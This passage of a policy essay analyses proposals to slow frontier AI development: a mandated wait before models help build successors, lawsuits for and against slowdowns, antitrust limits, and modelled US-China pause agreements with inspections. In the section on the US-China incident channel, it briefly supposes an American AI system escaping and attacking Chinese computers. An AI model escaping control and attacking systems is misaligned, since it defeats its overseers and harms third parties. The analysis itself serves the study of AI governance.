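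Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This wait is easier to measure than a research share because it depends on two dates, when training ended and when researchers first used the model. An evaluator inside the company could check both. Every American developer would have to wait equally long, so none would lose its place to another American developer.

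Developers could weaken the rule by releasing fewer models with larger improvements, or by calling a new model an update of an old one. The law would need a definition of "new model" based on capability or training effort, and somebody would have to keep revising it.

A more serious problem arises if China does not follow the rule. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends the takeoff model to a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. In that calibration, delaying the use of new models in research makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe, but makes a catastrophe more likely for the world as a whole. The delay has the most effect late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Gan also assumes that the follower learns half as much about safety each month as the leader, which makes any rule that helps the follower catch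 up look worse.

The follower takes longer to catch up if its own research or its access to the leader's ideas slows. This supports Amodei's proposal to combine domestic pacing with export controls, although the controls also make China less inclined to trust the plan.

### Suits for slowing down and for not stopping

On 18 September 2026, six days after the company heads endorsed pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly, which would give paying customers less for their money. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

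The main evidence in the news report is the public statements Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis made on 12 September. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that these statements were part of an agreement, since several people can favour the same policy without promising each other anything. In his essay, Amodei had recognised the risk and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

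Two months later, four nonprofits sued for the opposite reason. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, asks a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing frontier AI. The complaint relies on a state law against unfair business practices and argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. It cites the break-ins of 2026 as evidence that the harm has begun.

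The plaintiffs also use the companies' own warnings against them. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a passage in Anthropic's share prospectus about harm so great that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Executives who read the complaint may speak less openly about danger, which would make it harder for the public to judge the risk.

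A company could thus be sued both for slowing down with its rivals and for refusing to stop. But the two groups of plaintiffs are closer in their views than they seem. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers, told reporters that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. He objects to companies setting the limit themselves, and the nonprofits want a public authority to impose one. A court order against all five companies would set a common rule for most frontier AI development in the United States, but it would not reach Chinese developers. A judge may also be reluctant to decide the future of an industry under a general law on business practices.

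### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly is risky under either approach, because the law also protects competition over quality.

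Good intentions may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected their defence for assuming that competition itself was harmful. A company that argued that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

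Companies still have considerable freedom to cooperate on safety. They can publish research, develop shared tests and set technical standards, and each can decide on its own to slow down. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The law is least clear when a safety standard also determines the speed of development, as with a rule that no company may train a larger model until it has passed a certain test.

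For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, asked antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown should get special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. A review letter would give companies some reassurance, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing.

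Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law so that they could negotiate a slowdown among themselves, or it could set a limit by law. Under an exemption, the companies would control the terms, and could set a pace that suited the leaders or require a test that small competitors could not afford. Under a legal limit, each company would comply without needing an agreement with the others. The law could also include inspections and fines, which would be hard to enforce under a private agreement. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby for legislation together, even if it would reduce competition, so companies that want a common rule can ask for one.

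The administration has shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is a good reason not to let companies write the exemption themselves, but a weaker reason to oppose one written by Congress.

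### An agreement with China

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, but they did not agree to any limits on AI. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, and the Chinese government thought the attack was deliberate. Trump made clear that he did not want to go much further. Rugaber and colleagues quote his reason: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

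The AI Futures Project has proposed a far more ambitious agreement, called Plan A. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at inspected sites.

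In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests whether such a pause could last. If one country cheats, the other needs time to find out and respond before the cheat gains a decisive lead. In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind a leader that has stopped. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, but this help fades as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up.

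That time shrinks if both countries keep adding chips while they pause. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a country that breaks the agreement later starts with far more of it. Gan reports the times for the start and for months 18.9 and 24, and the other two times follow from the model's equations.

| Months into the pause | Computing power compared with the start | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up |
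|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 12 months |
| 12 | 4 times | 8.6 months |
| 18.9 | 9 times | 6.9 months |
| 24 | 16 times | 5.7 months |
| 60 | 1,024 times | 1.1 months |

The less time inspectors have to discover a breach, the more inspection it takes to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of discovering a breach each month. Their chance of discovering it is 72 percent over 12 months, but only 47 percent over six. To reach 72 percent in six months, they would need a 19 percent chance each month, nearly twice the original chance.

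Both countries will pay for inspections only as long as the inspections cost less than each gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the cost catches up with the gain after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it could not start. If both sides also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. All these figures depend on invented values for what each country gains, but they are well short of Plan A's five years.

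The table suggests a remedy, which is for the countries to freeze their computing power too. The follower would then still need about 12 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. A freeze would be expensive, because the same chips serve customers. It would also stop people from using more AI while research slows, which is one of the main attractions of pacing. Limiting the growth of computing power would be a compromise.

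An agreement is also easier to police when one side is clearly ahead. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On this account, the American lead, which Trump gave as his reason for not negotiating, is a reason to negotiate now, before it shrinks. But a follower has less reason to accept a pause that leaves it behind, as Roussel and colleagues showed with their model.

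#### Sharing knowledge with those who comply

A country that gains something from an agreement every year has a reason to stay in it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons can get access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accept inspections. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join, so joining was usually the better choice.

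Members of an AI agreement could share research and withhold it from anyone who broke the rules. The threat would matter to a follower that learns a lot from the leader. If the follower in Gan's example lost all access to the leader's ideas, the equations imply that it would need about 20 months to catch up instead of 12. But much of what followers learn from leaders is already public, and copying is hard to stop.

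Giving a follower better training methods rewards it for complying but reduces the leader's advantage, which leaves less time to respond if the follower cheats later. North Korea, for example, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sharing safety research is better because it makes the other side's systems less dangerous without necessarily making them more capable, though some safety techniques also improve a model's abilities. Members could also give each other access to finished AI services. A member that cheated would lose that access and would not have learned how to build the services itself.

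### The case that agreement is impossible

The Biological Weapons Convention is a strong precedent for people who consider a binding agreement impossible. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments took years to learn how large the programme was. A secret AI project could be even more tempting if its owner believed that a short lead would bring permanent power.

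Inspections would help, but Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is training may learn enough to copy it, or to sabotage it in a crisis. Gan's example leaves out this risk and counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, so it understates the burden of monitoring. Doubling the resources required was enough to prevent any agreement in the example.

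Counting chips is also difficult. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, but smuggled chips have already reached China despite American controls. If training methods keep improving, a project will need fewer chips each year to reach a forbidden level of capability, and inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

The sceptics' case is strongest against a long pause that depends on trust, and weaker against a short agreement between two countries that can watch each other's largest data centres and return to full speed if something looks wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles during the Cold War without trusting each other, because each could count the other's launchers from space. AI has no equivalent yet. Inspectors would need a way to check what a chip is computing without revealing the model. Unless someone develops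 one, the United States and China can verify how much computing power the other has much better than they can verify how it is used.

Even with good inspections, an agreement could fail because neither side expects it to work. In Gan's model, a continued race is also a stable outcome, even when both countries would gain from a pause they could enforce. A country that is sure the other will race has no reason to stop first or to pay for inspectors.
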